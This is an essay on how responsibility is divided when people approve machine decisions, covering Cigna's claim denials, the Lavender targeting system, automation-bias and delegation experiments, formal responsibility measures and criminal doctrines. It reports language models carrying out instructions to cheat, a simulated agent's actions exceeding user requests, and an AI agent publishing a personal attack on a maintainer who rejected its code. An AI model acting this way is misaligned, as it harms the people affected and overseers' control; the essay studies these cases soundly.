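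The reporters worked out that Cigna calculated a doctor's productivity score by multiplying the number of cases handled by the time allotted to each, then dividing by the hours worked. Under this formula, a doctor who spends eight minutes on every case allotted four scores 50 per cent. The formula exactly reproduced the scores of 87 per cent of the doctors listed. Cigna told Day to reach 70 per cent or risk dismissal. The company called Day a disgruntled former employee and said it forbids rubber-stamping and does not use the dashboard to track individual doctors' speed. Day could reject any single recommendation, but examining all of them with the same care put her job at risk.

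The Israeli military used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. The Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine revealed the system in April 2024, citing six unnamed intelligence officers. According to Fortune (2024), the officers said that Lavender had listed up to 37,000 people and was right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the person was male (Longreads, 2024). At that pace, an officer could approve 1,440 targets in an eight-hour day. If one in ten was wrong, Lavender would have misidentified up to 144 of them, and checking their sex would have caught few of those errors.

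The 20-second figure is much weaker evidence than the Cigna figure because it is one person's recollection rather than a company record. A later article, +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, attributes it to officers in general. According to The Conversation, the Israeli military replied that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, consider the reports of reviews lasting seconds likely incorrect, and think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, more responsibility lies with the commanders who chose that level and less with the officers who approved individual names.

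| Time per case | Basis for the figure | Cases in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | Company records of Cigna's bulk denials | 24,000 |
| 20 seconds | One officer's account of Lavender | 1,440 |
| 4 minutes | Time Cigna listed for advance approval of treatment | 120 |
| 30 minutes | Assumed time to read a benefits file properly | 16 |

### Experiments on automation bias

Even an approver with enough time may accept a machine's output without adequate checking, a tendency known as automation bias. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms alongside an AI's rating, which the researchers had made wrong in 12 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong.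 For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent, so even they gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI was wrong.

Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether more than 25 per cent of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their answer. They reversed their judgement in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a right answer in 38. Those 38 are about 7 per cent of all assessments, but the AI was right in many of the 560, so the rate at which wrong advice misled people was higher. Time pressure did not make changes from right to wrong more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

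Kahn and colleagues compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Wrong AI advice led cadets to switch to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds, and the public in 9.0 per cent. Counting only those rounds in which the AI's advice was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the rates at about 8 and 18 per cent. The result suggests that training helps but doesn't prove it, because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become common. Participants' careers and lives also didn't depend on their answers.

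One likely reason for the gap between the radiologists and everyone else is that the pathology experts and the cadets had committed to an answer before they saw the advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which asking people to decide first reduced over-reliance. The tasks also differed in difficulty, so the comparison is only suggestive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to account for their decisions.

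A more accurate tool can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A caseworker who sees about 33 mistaken demands a year has reason to keep checking. If the vendor improved the tool so that only one demand in a thousand was wrong, the caseworker would see a mistake about once every three years.

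### Experiments on delegation

People who set a tool's goals act before approvers do, and they have their own ways of avoiding responsibility. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. In the first, 597 Americans watched ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest. The others had to delegate the reporting to a machine. About 75 per cent asked for honesty when they had to write a rule for each number on the die, and about 50 per cent when they chose the data that would train the machine. Only about 15 per cent asked for it when they set a dial somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit. A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly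 the same figures.

The researchers counted only one of the dial's seven settings as honest, so about 14 per cent of people setting it at random would have been counted as honest. That makes the 15 per cent look worse than it is, but the main findings held when the researchers analysed the size of the reported numbers instead. They explain the findings by saying that a vague instruction lets people profit from cheating without telling anyone to cheat. For example, a benefits manager can tell a vendor to maximise the money recovered without telling it to bill people who owe nothing.

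Further experiments compared how people and language models carried out instructions. In one, which used a die-roll task, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for the models and 975 other people to follow. In another, participants could keep more money by under-reporting income that the researchers taxed for the Red Cross. When told to be completely dishonest, human agents complied about 25 to 40 per cent of the time, even though refusing cost them money. The models complied about 60 per cent of the time in the tax experiment and 95 per cent in the die-roll one. These were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which are all now old, so their figures may not hold for current models. The human refusals do not depend on the model, and an organisation loses them when it has a machine carry out instructions instead of a person.

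### The moral crumple zone and the excused approver

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a person can take the blame for a system they barely controlled. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the expense of the nearest person. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. The pilots made errors, but years of automated flight had given them little practice at the manual flying they suddenly had to do. The subpostmasters are a clearer example, although Horizon was ordinary accounting software, because they paid for shortfalls they had no means of checking.

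A machine's recommendation does not by itself excuse the person who approves it. An Israeli officer told the Guardian that the machine had made it easier to carry out large numbers of strikes. It may well have felt easier, but that does not lessen anyone's responsibility. An approver who had the time, information, competence and power to reject a recommendation is as responsible for accepting it as if it had come from a colleague.

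If the organisation withheld one of those four things, most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the review. Kahn and colleagues argue similarly that if standing military procedures call for operators to trust a tool more than its accuracy warrants, the cause of an error lies with senior commanders rather than with operator bias.

Responsibility is hard to assign when an approver knows that the check is meaningless and signs anyway. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds cannot know which ones are wrong, and so is hardly to blame for any particular error. But the doctor knows that no review took place and, by signing, tells the patient that one did. The doctor is responsible for that false assurance, and so is the manager who set up a process that depends on it.

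In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) place both failures in a wider pattern they call accountability displacement. Their study combines 15 earlier papers, one case, and a new analysis of 27 interviews with AI professionals that they had conducted for another project. In this pattern, organisations disclaim liability and observers blame the software, both of which are familiar from Nissenbaum's barriers. People who defer to a machine also stop reasoning for themselves. And an organisation may assign responsibility to someone who has no authority to intervene. Nguyen and colleagues call this nominal responsibility, and it is close to Elish's crumple zone. The evidence on it is thin, at three passages from the papers and three from the interviews.

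In the case that Nguyen and colleagues discuss, no human approved the machine's output. In early 2026, an AI agent running on OpenClaw, open-source software for agents that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. For more than a week nobody could identify the person running the agent, and about a quarter of the comments the maintainer saw took the agent's side. Nguyen and colleagues argue that in some arrangements accountability is impossible regardless of effort. Their argument is convincing if a piece of software is the only thing that could be punished. But they accept that new rules could restore accountability under most of their other conditions, and a duty to register the operators of AI agents would have provided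 the operator's name in this case.

### When human approval works

Imperfect approvers can still prevent a good deal of harm. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated AI agent that attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action and stopped about 60 per cent of the seven, which is a poor record but the best of the three groups. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions and stopped about 54 per cent. A third group wrote rules in advance and stopped only about 40 per cent, mostly because people chose "ask me" as their rule and then said yes when asked. If the benefits department's caseworkers caught 60 per cent of its mistaken demands, 1,200 of the 2,000 people would keep their money.

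Human review also introduces errors. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

Organisations can make approvers more likely to catch errors by asking them for fewer decisions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports on AI agents, found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Microsoft's proposal to send people only the actions that are uncertain or have a high impact. Checking for uncertainty alone would miss mistakes that seem certain to be correct,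 such as the outdated label on the school in Minab, so people have to review high-impact actions even when they seem certain.

Explanations are a less reliable remedy. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easier than doing the task unaided. A caseworker could easily check a score if shown the payslip that conflicts with it, but not if shown a list of 40 weighted factors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes moving reviewers between tasks and having them regularly work without AI, so that they keep the skills they need to disagree with it.

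All of this costs money. At half an hour each, the benefits department's 20,000 files would take 10,000 hours a year, the full-time work of about six of its sixty caseworkers. Cigna would have found it much harder. Spending four minutes on each of its 300,000 denials would have taken 20,000 hours, or more than 60 doctors working full-time for those two months. Its dashboard covered only a little over 70 doctors. The executive who developed PxDx told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more doctors. But Cigna could also have paid small claims without review, as it did before PxDx when reviewing a claim cost more than the claim was worth.

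## Dividing responsibility among many contributors

Even if an inquiry into the benefits department excused every caseworker who could not have found a mistake, it would still have to consider many others, from the vendor's engineers to the heads of the department. Philosophers disagree about how to divide responsibility among them. Some start from what each person did, and others from the organisation, the shared project or the task of repairing the harm.

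### Individuals, organisations and shared projects

Thompson judges people individually, by what each did and what excuse each has. The best argument for this is fairness, since people answer only for what they could affect and can't escape blame just because many others were involved. It also gives a caseworker a reason to read the files, because a colleague's carelessness will not excuse their own.

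The approach works poorly when no single act changes the outcome. Suppose five reviewers look at each demand, and the department cancels it only if at least three refuse to approve it. If all five approve a mistaken demand, each can truthfully say that refusing alone would have changed nothing. Under the looser test of causation that Thompson takes from Hart and Honoré, all five still count as causes, but the test does not measure how much each contributed. Thompson's shortfall also remains, because the harm may be greater than all the individual faults combined.

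*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) assigns that remainder to institutions. It gives each party a weight between 0 and 1, based on the party's causal contribution and what it could reasonably have foreseen. If the vendor's weight were 0.2, the manager's 0.3 and the caseworkers' 0.2 in total, the other 0.3 would go to any institution that could have closed the gap, for example through monitoring or compensation, and failed to. This is sensible where a regulator neglected its job, but it still leaves the remainder unassigned where no institution could have done anything.

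Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can itself be a responsible agent. To be responsible, it must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the evidence about its options, and control which one it takes. Their best evidence is the discursive dilemma, in which a group reaches a decision that none of its members supports. For example, three managers might agree to buy the risk tool if it is accurate, lawful and affordable. One doubts its accuracy, another its legality and the third its affordability, so each would reject it. But if they vote on each criterion separately, the tool passes all three votes by two to one, and the department buys it. Jiang and Naumov also discuss this dilemma in *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025).

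Many people object that an organisation has no conscience and cannot go to prison. A fine on the benefits department would fall on taxpayers, including the people it wrongly billed. Blaming the organisation may also shield its members, although List and Pettit hold them responsible as well. Porter and colleagues accept that institutions can be morally responsible, but only because the individuals in them can choose how to act. On their view, the three managers cannot blame the department for the purchase, because they chose to vote that way.

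Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) argues that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, whether or not their part made any difference. Kutz's main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that the city would still have burned if any single crew had not flown. This principle applies directly to the five reviewers, who all meant to take part in approving the demand.

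Kutz's test is hard to apply to the reviewers because it is unclear what they meant to take part in. They intended to help recover overpayments, which is a legitimate aim, and none of them intended to take money from people who owed nothing. Nobody joined a project of "wrongly billing claimants", but if the shared project is "running the benefits system", even the receptionist took part. A vendor that sells the same score to forty clients may not share in any client's project. The test works better once people know about the harm. Anyone at the Post Office who knew in 2010 about the bugs in Horizon, which was ordinary accounting software, and kept helping with prosecutions could no longer describe the project in such innocent terms. Criminal courts have their own tests of participation.

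In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Iris Marion Young shifts attention from blame to reform. She considers injustices such as sweatshop labour, to which millions of shoppers contribute through ordinary clothes purchases. She argues that people who contribute to such a process share a duty to work together to change it, and that the duty is heavier for those who have more power over the process or benefit more from it. In the benefits department, even before anyone agreed on who was to blame, the manager could raise the cut-off and the caseworkers could jointly insist on seeing payslips.

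The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to Young's book that people who neglect a duty of this kind deserve blame. If the manager had a duty to fix the cut-off in January and has done nothing by December, he or she is at fault for those eleven months. Nussbaum seems right, and her point makes Young's idea more useful to an inquiry, because the idea then covers officials who inherited a bad system and left it running. Young never meant her idea to replace blame for specific wrongs.

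### Degrees of responsibility and blame

None of these approaches measures how much one reviewer contributed. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a number for it. They count how many other people would have had to act differently before this person's choice became decisive. If the smallest such number is k, the person's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1).

Someone who was not a cause scores 0. When a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter scores 1/6. When the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so those voters each score 1.

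The same calculation for the five reviewers depends on how many refusals it takes to stop the demand:

| Refusals needed to stop the demand | How the five voted | Other changes needed (k) | Score of each approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | All approved | 2 | 1/3 |
| Three | Four approved, one refused | 1 | 1/2 |
| Three | Three approved, two refused | 0 | 1 |
| One | All approved | 0 | 1 |

Stopping the demand would have taken three refusals in the first row, but any reviewer could have stopped it alone in the last row.

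The scores total 5/3 in the first row and 5 in the last, not 1, so they are no use for dividing the cost of compensation. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a different measure, the Shapley value, which averages the difference each participant makes over every order in which they could join the group. When all five approve, it gives each reviewer 1/5 under either rule. Those shares add up to 1, but they do not show that under one of the rules any reviewer could have prevented the harm.

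An organisation can lower every reviewer's responsibility score by changing its procedure, without anyone becoming more careful. When all the reviewers approve, each scores 1 divided by the number of refusals needed to block approval. If a department went from requiring three refusals among five reviewers to requiring five among nine, each reviewer's score would fall from 1/3 to 1/5.

The score also depends on how the modeller represents the events. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's arrives first. Each scores 1/2 if the model records only who threw, but Suzy scores 1 and Billy 0 if it also records whose rock hit. Suzy's score falls back to 1/2 if the modeller rules out the possibility that Billy's accurate throw misses. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) refines the underlying definition of causation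 to include normality, since people judge causes partly by what is normal.

Responsibility in this sense does not depend on what people knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they believed before acting. It is the average of the person's degrees of responsibility in the situations they thought possible, weighted by the probability of each situation. For example, in a firing squad of ten, only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The person who fired it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

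Suppose a reviewer knows that one demand in ten is mistaken, sees nothing unusual in the file, and expects the other four reviewers to approve. The reviewer's blame for a mistaken demand is 1/10 × 1/3, or 1/30, if three refusals are needed to stop it, and 1/10 if one is enough. A reviewer who sincerely believes that the tool never makes mistakes has no blame under either rule. A reviewer who has read a payslip that proves the demand wrong has blame of 1/3 if three refusals are needed and 1 if one is enough.

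This definition assigns less blame to a reviewer who never opened the file, or to a doctor who never learned that a drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Chockler and Halpern use the doctor to show that a court can judge people by what they should have known instead of what they believed. By that standard, the reviewer's blame rises from 1/30 to 1/3 if the payslip was in the file. Which beliefs to use is a moral or legal decision that the formula does not settle, and it affects the answer far more than the arithmetic does.

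Robodebt, which used simple division and no machine learning, shows the problem with judging people only by what they believed. The Cabinet committee that approved it had not been told about income averaging, so by that standard its members bear little blame. The officials who knew about the 2014 legal advice and left it out of the submission bear more, but they also reduced the blame of everyone they kept uninformed. An inquiry that considered only actual beliefs would reward officials for keeping ministers ignorant.

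Chockler and Halpern deliberately exclude a person's intentions and alternatives from their measure. They say that President Truman was partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging whether he acted wrongly requires knowing what else he could have done. Because it excludes intentions, their measure cannot distinguish a reviewer who wanted to punish claimants from one who was exhausted.

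### Gaps and diffusion in approval procedures

The computer scientist Pavel Naumov and his co-authors published several proofs in 2025 that use a stricter test, under which a person is responsible for an outcome only if they could at some point have prevented it, whatever anyone else did. A procedure has a gap if the outcome can occur with nobody responsible for it. It has diffusion if two or more people can be responsible at once, which lets each blame the others.

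When all five reviewers approve a demand, the result is either a responsibility gap or diffusion, depending on how many refusals would have stopped it. If three were needed, no reviewer alone could have guaranteed that the demand would stop, so there is a gap. If one was enough, each reviewer could have guaranteed it, so there is diffusion. The result also depends on how strict the test is. In the three-refusal case, which is a gap under Naumov's test, Chockler and Halpern would give each reviewer a degree of responsibility of 1/3.

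Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, consider procedures in which everyone can see the earlier decisions. They proved that such a procedure avoids a responsibility gap, an outcome for which nobody is responsible, only if somebody gets the power to settle the matter either way at some point, however events unfold. They call this an elected dictatorship. One of their examples is the launch of American nuclear missiles, which requires an order from the president and two officers turning keys at the same time. All three are responsible for a launch because any of them could have prevented it, but nobody is responsible if an ordered launch fails, because none of them could have ensured its success. In another example, a university dean hands an unpopular decision to a committee of three. No committee member can control the majority vote, but the dean could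 have decided alone and so remains responsible.

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, proved that when people decide in turn, they can avoid diffusion of responsibility only through an "elected dictatorship", in which the group chooses one person to make the decision alone. With two people, one of them must hold all the power from the start.

Those proofs count good outcomes as well as bad ones, but a benefits department mainly needs to know who is responsible for the bad ones. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, count only the bad outcome and let each person act once, in a fixed order. The order can affect who is responsible. In their example, Ann, Bob and Charles will be disqualified from a salsa competition unless Ann's costume matches the colour of one of the men's. If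 they choose independently, nobody can guarantee a match, so there is a responsibility gap. If Ann chooses first, either man can match her, and both are responsible if neither does. If she chooses last, she alone is responsible for a mismatch.

Changing the order in which people decide does not always make someone responsible. In many American states, a prisoner escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor support it. If the board refuses, the governor cannot save the prisoner, and the board could not have guaranteed that the prisoner would live because the governor might have refused too. Under the strict test, nobody is responsible for the execution, whoever decides first. Jiang and Naumov acknowledge that one could instead hold both responsible, because each took a step that ensured the execution.

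It follows from their proofs that a procedure which always leaves exactly one person responsible for harm must let one person settle each case either way. That gives the designer of an approval procedure a real trade-off. Suppose each reviewer refuses 60 per cent of mistaken demands and 10 per cent of correct ones, and that they judge independently. The department's 20,000 demands, of which 2,000 are mistaken, would then turn out as follows:

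| Procedure | Responsible for a mistaken demand that every reviewer approved | Mistaken demands stopped | Correct demands stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | That reviewer | 1,200 of 2,000 | 1,800 of 18,000 |
| Five reviewers, one refusal stops it | All five | About 1,980 | About 7,370 |
| Five reviewers, three refusals stop it | Nobody | About 1,365 | About 150 |

The three-refusal rule has the worst gap but is more accurate than a single reviewer on both counts. A designer who cared only about having one clearly responsible person would choose the single reviewer and let through 800 mistaken demands. The figures for five reviewers are optimistic, because reviewers who all see the same misleading score will tend to make the same mistake. Even so, a procedure with clear responsibility can be worse for the people it affects.

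Large procedures are hard to check for gaps or diffusion of responsibility. Jiang and Naumov proved that no efficient general method exists for detecting either, under standard assumptions about computation. Five reviewers voting yes or no can produce only 32 combinations, which a person could check by hand, but forty people or programs can produce more than a trillion.

A designer can still be responsible for a gap in responsibility. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov imagine a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible. If the chair assigned nobody, no one is responsible for the missing review, but the chair is responsible for that gap. They call this second-order responsibility and prove that if each of n people acts once, in turn, somebody is always responsible at some order no higher than n. Similarly, a benefits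 manager who adopted the three-refusal rule when they could have named a single final reviewer is responsible for the resulting gap. Given the table above, the manager may also have a good justification for it.

### Whether AI creates a new responsibility gap

These proofs apply equally to people and machines, so they give no reason to think that AI creates a responsibility gap of its own. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) tried to find the point at which it does. They set four conditions for dividing responsibility among individual agents. Agents are responsible only if they helped cause the outcome, and only to the extent that they could foresee it. At least one agent must bear a substantial share, and the shares must cover the whole outcome. They proved that no division can meet all four conditions once humans and AI influence each other in a loop and the AI agents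 act independently enough of human beliefs and approval. More oversight helps only if it makes the AI less autonomous.

The proof shows which conditions conflict, but not which one to give up. Thompson, who accepted a shortfall, would give up the last condition. The proof does not apply to the benefits department as it stands, because the department's chain runs in one direction. It could apply if the tool were much more autonomous and the vendor kept retraining it on the caseworkers' decisions.

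Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the term "responsibility gap" covers four different problems. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) has since applied their scheme to people who work with swarms of robots in emergencies. The middle column of the table gives examples that don't involve machine learning, from Robodebt, Horizon and the benefits department.

| Gap | Example without machine learning | What AI can add |
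|---|---|---|
| Culpability: everyone involved has a valid excuse | Three managers buy a tool that each of them opposed | Errors that are harder to foresee |
| Moral accountability: people cannot explain their decisions to each other | Subpostmasters could not explain shortfalls that Horizon had calculated | Results that even the developer cannot explain |
| Public accountability: citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body | The Ombudsman received misleading evidence about Robodebt | More discretion for data analysts and private vendors, whom the public rarely sees |
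| Active responsibility: people do not recognise or carry out their duty to prevent harm | Officials left a draft legal advice on Robodebt unfinished | Users without the training to resist pressure to misuse a system |

Llorca Albareda argues in *Uncovering the Gap* (2024), and again in the full article of the same title (2025), that the supposed AI responsibility gap always turns into an older problem. If an AI system is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, people and machines together form a responsible group, much like List and Pettit's organisations. If it cannot, only the humans around it can, and the difficulty is the problem of many hands. Llorca Albareda accepts, however, that AI adds new things to be responsible for, such as enormous datasets and the criteria used in training, and that its wide use increases the harm.

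*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) describes one way AI worsens the problem of many hands. When a language model refuses a request, the refusal comes from its training data, human rankings of its answers and its developer's written principles all at once. Many people's work is combined in a single model, and nobody can separate out one person's part. Most institutions pass an important judgement through several people who can catch each other's mistakes, and a single model also removes that protection.

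Llorca Albareda's argument works less well when few people are involved. If a hobbyist builds, trains and runs a learning program alone, and it harms somebody in a way that nobody could have predicted, there are no other contributors to share the blame. Either the hobbyist is at fault for releasing something unpredictable, or the harm was an accident and nobody is at fault. Matthias would call the second case a responsibility gap, but ordinary machines also cause accidents that are nobody's fault.

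Some philosophers consider it acceptable that nobody is to blame for some harms. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and that society tolerates this if the risk is as low as is feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who discuss this argument, reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while nobody has settled what it means for AI. That is a strong reply for now, but regulators and courts could supply the missing standard.

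Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks that too many people are responsible, and denies that there is a responsibility gap. He starts from a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. It would be callous for the driver to call it bad luck and leave. He owes the parents an explanation, even if he can say only that he took every care. Kiener concludes that people must answer for harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, whether or not they were at fault. When a self-driving vehicle kills someone, the people who must answer can include engineers, testers, compliance officers and users.

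On Kiener's view, a caseworker who could not have spotted the mistake would still owe the 2,000 wrongly billed claimants an explanation. That would be valuable to them, but it would not fill the gap Matthias described, which concerned blame. Each claimant would also have dozens of people to question, each of whom knew only a small part of what happened. Kiener accepts that dealing with so many responsible people is the real challenge, and it is much the same problem as diffusion.

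Others think the problem lies in the concept of a responsibility gap. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace the dispute to an old disagreement about how far responsibility depends on feelings such as resentment. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the term with two narrower ones, one for cases where it is difficult to find out who is to blame and one for cases where control is in the wrong place. Da Silva's *Responsibility Gaps* (2024) notes that philosophers also debate such gaps in governments and companies.

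The cases so far support the view that this is a worse version of an old problem rather than a new kind of responsibility gap. Such a gap would require harm that came from something a model had learned, that nobody could have foreseen even as a risk, and that happened despite reasonable care by everyone who built, tested and used the model. Robodebt and Horizon used no machine learning. In the Dutch case, people chose the nationality input and the repayment rule, and in Minab the wrong label was already in the database. The case of the AI agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer comes closer because no human approved what it published, but somebody had set it running.

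## Criminal liability for those who ordered, approved or built

A criminal conviction usually requires a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. Both are hard to prove against people who gave orders, signed approvals or wrote software while somebody else did the killing. Courts developed four legal doctrines to deal with such people, largely in response to war crimes and mass murder. These doctrines would rarely matter to the benefits department, because wrongly billing 2,000 people is not normally a crime unless somebody did it dishonestly.

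Suppose an army at war uses an AI tool that lists suspected enemy fighters. A developer built the tool, a commander orders a unit to bomb the people on the list, and an approver in the unit signs off on each name. Some of the dead turn out to be civilians.

### Four doctrines

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), the superior must have had effective control over the people who committed the crime and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures against it. Military commanders are liable if they knew or should have known of the crimes. Civilian superiors are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

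"Should have known" is an unusually low standard for such serious crimes, but it applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. If the approver honestly and reasonably mistook a civilian for a fighter, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. Commanders who are far away are also harder to convict. In 2018 ICC appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese leader whose troops had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. One reason was that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the limits on what he could do from another country.

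The German jurist Claus Roxin proposed the theory of perpetration through an organisation in 1963, after Israel had tried Adolf Eichmann, who organised deportations to the death camps. Lawyers already accepted that someone who tricks or forces another person into a crime is its real perpetrator. Roxin argued that the head of certain organisations is a perpetrator too, even when the subordinate acts freely and is also guilty, because the organisation can immediately replace anyone who refuses the order. The theory applies only if the leader intends the crime and gives orders within a hierarchy of interchangeable people, and the organisation operates outside the law.

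An Argentine court used Roxin's theory against the country's former military rulers in 1985, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice used it in 1994 against East German leaders for killings at the border. It would cover a commander who knew that the list consisted of civilians. Roxin's requirement that the organisation operate outside the law would exclude most armies and government agencies, although German judges have been willing to relax it. The theory is not needed when software replaces the subordinates, because a person who uses a tool to commit a crime is the perpetrator.

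Joint criminal enterprise applies to people who share a criminal plan. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set out the doctrine in 1999 in the case of Duško Tadić. In its basic form, the accused must contribute significantly to the plan and intend the crime. A second form covers prison camps, where the accused must know about the system of abuse and intend to further it. The third and most disputed form adds crimes that were outside the plan but foreseeable. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) calls this a negligence standard, but the Tadić judges also required that the accused willingly took the risk.

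Critics call the third form of joint criminal enterprise guilt by association. The tribunal for Cambodia refused to apply it, and the Rome Statute leaves it out. Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake have nevertheless proposed using it for armies that rely on AI, so that taking part in the system would be enough for guilt. Scharf and Bazzy reject this because it does too little to connect each person's state of mind to the crime. The proposal also fails because the third form requires a criminal plan, and a plan to bomb enemy fighters is lawful.

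The Yugoslav tribunal defined aiding and abetting as giving help that has a substantial effect on a crime, knowing that it will help. The Rome Statute is stricter about ordinary assistance, requiring that the person act for the purpose of making the crime easier. It also has a separate rule for people who contribute to a group's crime knowing what the group intends.

Complicity is the doctrine most likely to reach a developer. The best precedent is a 1946 case in which a British military court in Hamburg sentenced to death Bruno Tesch, whose firm supplied the poison gas Zyklon B to Auschwitz, and his deputy Karl Weinbacher, because they knew that the SS was killing people with it. The court acquitted the firm's technician, Joachim Drosihn, after its legal adviser said that even knowledge would not make him guilty if he had no power to influence or stop the supply. A chief executive who keeps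 a targeting tool running after learning that the army uses it to murder civilians is in a position like Tesch's, while a junior engineer at the same company may be closer to Drosihn's.

| Doctrine | Commander | Approver | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command responsibility | Liable for failing to stop or punish subordinates' crimes that the commander should have known about | Liable only if the approver also commands others | Not liable, because a developer has no authority over soldiers |
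| Perpetration through an organisation | Liable for ordering the crime | Guilty of the crime itself or of assisting it, but not under this doctrine | Not liable without control of the organisation |
| Joint criminal enterprise | Liable if the commander shares the criminal plan | Liable if the approver shares the plan and contributes significantly | Liable on the same terms, which are hard to prove against an outside supplier |
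| Aiding and abetting | Liable for knowingly helping another unit's crime | Liable for signing while knowing that the target is a civilian | Liable for knowingly supplying or maintaining a tool for the crime |

### The German camp-staff cases

For decades, West German prosecutors mostly charged the staff of Nazi camps only if they could prove a specific act, such as a shooting or a selection for the gas chambers. This required a witness who remembered the person and the occasion, and few prisoners had survived. At the Frankfurt Auschwitz trial of 1963 to 1965, the prosecutors under Fritz Bauer argued that the camp was a single crime and that everyone who had knowingly helped to run it was guilty. The court rejected this argument and required proof of individual acts. In 1969 the Federal Court of Justice agreed with the trial court, reasoning that otherwise even a doctor who treated only the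 guards would be an accessory to murder.

The practice changed in 2011, when a Munich court convicted John Demjanjuk as an accessory to 28,060 murders. He had been a guard at Sobibor, a camp in occupied Poland that existed only to kill people, and the figure was the number of murders the judges could establish for the months he served. No witness could connect him to a particular death, but the judges held that every guard there had helped the killing to continue. The court sentenced him to five years in prison. He died in 2012 while his appeal was pending, so the judgment never became final.

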